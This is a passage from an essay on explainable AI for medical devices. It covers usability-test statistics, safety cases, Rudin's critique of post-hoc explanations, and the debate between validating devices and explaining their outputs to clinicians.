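Suppose that a share p of all intended users would misread an explanation. The chance that 15 randomly chosen users all read it correctly is (1 − p)¹⁵. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

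p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Even if all 15 users in a test read the explanation correctly, almost one in five users overall could therefore misread it. If one of the 15 misreads it, the limit rises to 28 per cent. The table shows how the limit falls in larger tests in which everyone succeeds.

| Users tested, all successful | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 user in 10 |
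|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 21% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1% | almost zero |

Testing with fifteen users is a reasonable way to find faults in a design. A fault that affects one user in five would appear in about 96 per cent of such tests, and the maker could then correct it. But a guarantee would require showing that failures are rare, which is a different task from finding common faults.

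Giving each user more cases does not make up for testing few users. If 15 users each read 20 explanations correctly, the maker has 300 correct readings but still only 15 users. This is little evidence that someone with less training or worse eyesight than any of them would also read the explanations correctly.

The tasks in a usability test matter as much as the number of users. A maker can easily test whether users understand that "CASE PROCESSED" does not exclude disease. To find out whether they recognise wrong outputs, the maker has to include some and count how many the users accept. Usability tests also don't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the network. All 15 users might correctly report that a heatmap highlights the edge of the lung, even though the network relied on a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

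### Explanations in a safety case

Engineers in several safety-critical industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. They divide a broad claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. For a pneumothorax detector, the broad claim might be that radiologists who use it do not miss more cases than they would without it. The smaller claims could be that the network is accurate on the hospital's patients, that it responds to signs of disease, and that radiologists notice when it is wrong.

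Alattal and colleagues see a role for explanations when no specification defines exactly what a model should do. For example, nobody has listed every way a collapsed lung can appear, so a developer cannot check a network against such a list. Explanations let clinicians check instead whether the network's predictions rest on reliable clinical variables and agree with medical knowledge. Alattal and colleagues also say a manufacturer should prefer an interpretable model to an opaque one if the two perform about equally well.

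A clean heatmap is weak evidence that the network responds to disease, as the experiments with planted cues showed, so the safety case would also need tests at other hospitals and on altered images. A suspicious heatmap still gives the developer a reason to investigate.

The claim about radiologists is harder to support. Suppose a device is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. Errors get through in 0.5 per cent of cases if users catch 90 per cent of them, but in 2.5 per cent if users catch only half. To show with 95 per cent confidence that users catch at least 90 per cent, the maker would need them to catch 29 independent errors in a row. Users would have to read about 580 ordinary cases to see 29 errors, unless the researchers added errors on purpose.

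A maker who cannot produce this evidence can still write a sound safety case, but would have to base it on the device's own error rate, limits to its use and monitoring after sale. The explanation might still add some benefit, but the safety case would not depend on it.

### Can a post-hoc explanation be completely faithful?

Cynthia Rudin, arguing for interpretable models in 2019, raised a logical objection to post-hoc explanation. An explanation that completely matched a network's computation would be equivalent to the network, so the hospital could use the explanation alone. An explanation worth having alongside the network must therefore differ from it somewhere. Because users cannot tell where, they have reason to doubt both the explanation and the network.

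This argument is convincing for surrogate models. A doctor who reads a surrogate decision tree cannot know whether it agrees with the device on the next patient without running the device. If developers improved the tree until it agreed with the device for every possible patient, the device would be redundant.

But an explanation can be true without being complete. "With normal blood pressure, this alarm would not have sounded" is exactly true if the software has run the network on that altered case and found no alarm, even though the statement does not reproduce the network. A verified sufficient reason is also true but incomplete. Rudin's argument shows that no separate explanation can describe a network completely, but it does not show that every explanation must contain a falsehood.

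An explanation that is true but incomplete can still mislead, for example when a screen shows only one of two signs that would each trigger an alarm. Rudin's argument also doesn't prove that a fully readable alternative exists, since concept and prototype networks for scans still depend on layers that nobody can read.

Rudin also objects that a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced a network's output. Even if the heatmap is perfectly faithful, the doctor still has to guess what the network detected there.

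### Validation instead of explanation

Other critics would rely on more thorough testing of devices instead of explanations of individual outputs. Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations give doctors only a substitute for understanding. They consider these explanations rationalisations, and so a poor guide to action. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, illustrate the point with a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about their own role. Lack of money might be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding more money would not change the decision.

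A doctor could make the same mistake with a device. If its screen attributes a high risk score to a patient's weight but the network responded to something correlated with weight, the score may not change when the patient loses weight.

In the same year, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accepted that explanations can help developers understand a model's general behaviour, but argued that they are unreliable for individual patients. A user must judge whether an explanation makes sense, often by intuition alone. They added that even a correct account of how a network reached its output does not show that the output is right. Both groups would focus on evidence of safety and accuracy, including tests on patients from outside the development data.

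The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar position in 2019 by comparing AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium although its mechanism is uncertain. They were justified because they had evidence that the drugs worked. London also distrusts plausible mechanisms, because many treatments that made theoretical sense turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a hospital that chose an interpretable but less accurate device would be sacrificing patients' health for a feeling of understanding.

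The case for validation is strong because it measures what patients need. A trial can show that a device leads to missed cancers even if nobody understands why. But few makers have run such trials, as the record of authorised devices shows. And when a validated device gives a surprising result for one patient, the doctor cannot tell from its average accuracy whether that result is wrong.

### The replies

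Hatherley and colleagues answer that explanations can be useful without reproducing a network's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons for a judgement that differ from how they reached it, and their colleagues still rely on those reasons. Scientists also learn from models that are literally false, such as idealised descriptions of gases.

The comparison with science is helpful but incomplete. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, for example at high pressure, and then use another equation. A radiologist has no comparable rule for when a heatmap stops being reliable.

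Defenders of explanation also point to benefits in experiments. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists detecting lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This supports the use of explanation as a safeguard, but several studies of clinicians found that explanations did not protect them against wrong predictions.

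Wang and Yin found that some explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Their tasks concerned reoffending and forest cover, so the result may not apply to a radiologist reading a scan, and researchers have hardly tested this ability in clinicians.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage over-reliance, but think this risk can be managed. They suggest showing several explanations or recommendations, making users wait 30 seconds, or asking users for their own judgement first. Asking for a judgement first may not be enough, because geneticists in the facial-photograph experiment gave their own answer before they saw the network's and still lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy when the network was wrong.

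They also argue that, as justification, a doctor can combine an explanation with information about who built the device, how it was tested and where it is known to fail. That seems right, but most of the support then comes from the tests, so a critic could accept the proposal and still question what the heatmap added.

In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) argue that makers can provide both validation and explanation, and need not choose between them. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol people who differ from ordinary patients. Explanations can help developers decide which models deserve a trial. According to Cinà and colleagues, developers discard the vast majority of models before that stage because explanations show they are clinically implausible. The paper gives no figures for this claim, but this use of explanation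 does not depend on a busy clinician.

They reply to the comparison with drugs that medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that an operator needs to control. A defender of London could answer that these specialists need to know when a machine fails, which testing can show, rather than how it reached a particular result.

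A better reason to treat AI differently from drugs is that a network's performance can change when its input data change. A tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, but a network may be used with new scanners, patients and imaging methods. Cinà and colleagues therefore want closer human oversight of AI than of ordinary treatments. Explanations may help staff notice such a change, but repeated local testing would detect a drop in accuracy more directly. When IAIA-BL, the interpretable breast-mass model, was used at a new hospital, its explanations still highlighted the right parts of the images, but its accuracy fell.

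Cinà and colleagues also think that Ghassemi and colleagues generalise too far from images. A highlighted patch of a scan could mean many things, but "glucose" in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason. This difference is important for naming the evidence but helps less with recognising errors, since the group convened by the UK regulator accepted every reason LIME gave for a false heart-attack warning.

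They suggest that regulators' guidelines could allow explanation techniques without prescribing a particular one, and could require makers to justify the technique they choose. This would suit a field in which the right method depends on the question, and it would give reviewers a specific claim to test.

### Questions of fact and questions about what patients are owed

Experiments could settle much of this dispute. Controlled trials can show whether doctors catch more errors with an explanation. Researchers can also find out whether explanations reveal false cues earlier than tests at another hospital would, and whether a readable network is less accurate than the best opaque one for a given task. Ghassemi and colleagues would have to reconsider part of their case if heatmaps reliably helped radiologists reject false alarms, as would Hatherley and colleagues if careful trials kept finding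 no effect.

Experiments would leave other parts of the question open. Suppose that an opaque device misses 5 cancers in 100 and a readable one misses 7. A study can establish those numbers, but it cannot determine whether a hospital may accept two more missed cancers in every 100 so that doctors can see the reasoning, whether patients should be able to choose, or what error rate a guarantee should allow.

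People also disagree about whether patients are owed reasons even when those reasons don't improve their health. Someone who values only health outcomes could abandon explanations if they made no difference to those outcomes. Cinà and colleagues would find that harder, because they fear that care would become dehumanising if clinicians merely carried out what a machine had shown to be effective. They see a clinician's ability to engage with the machine as part of good care.

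Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real content produced about as much reported trust as genuine ones. Suppose such an empty explanation also made doctors slightly more accurate, perhaps because it made them pause. If only benefits mattered, it would seem acceptable for a maker to display it. Anyone who thinks that doctors and patients are owed a true account of the machine would have to object, even if patients did better.
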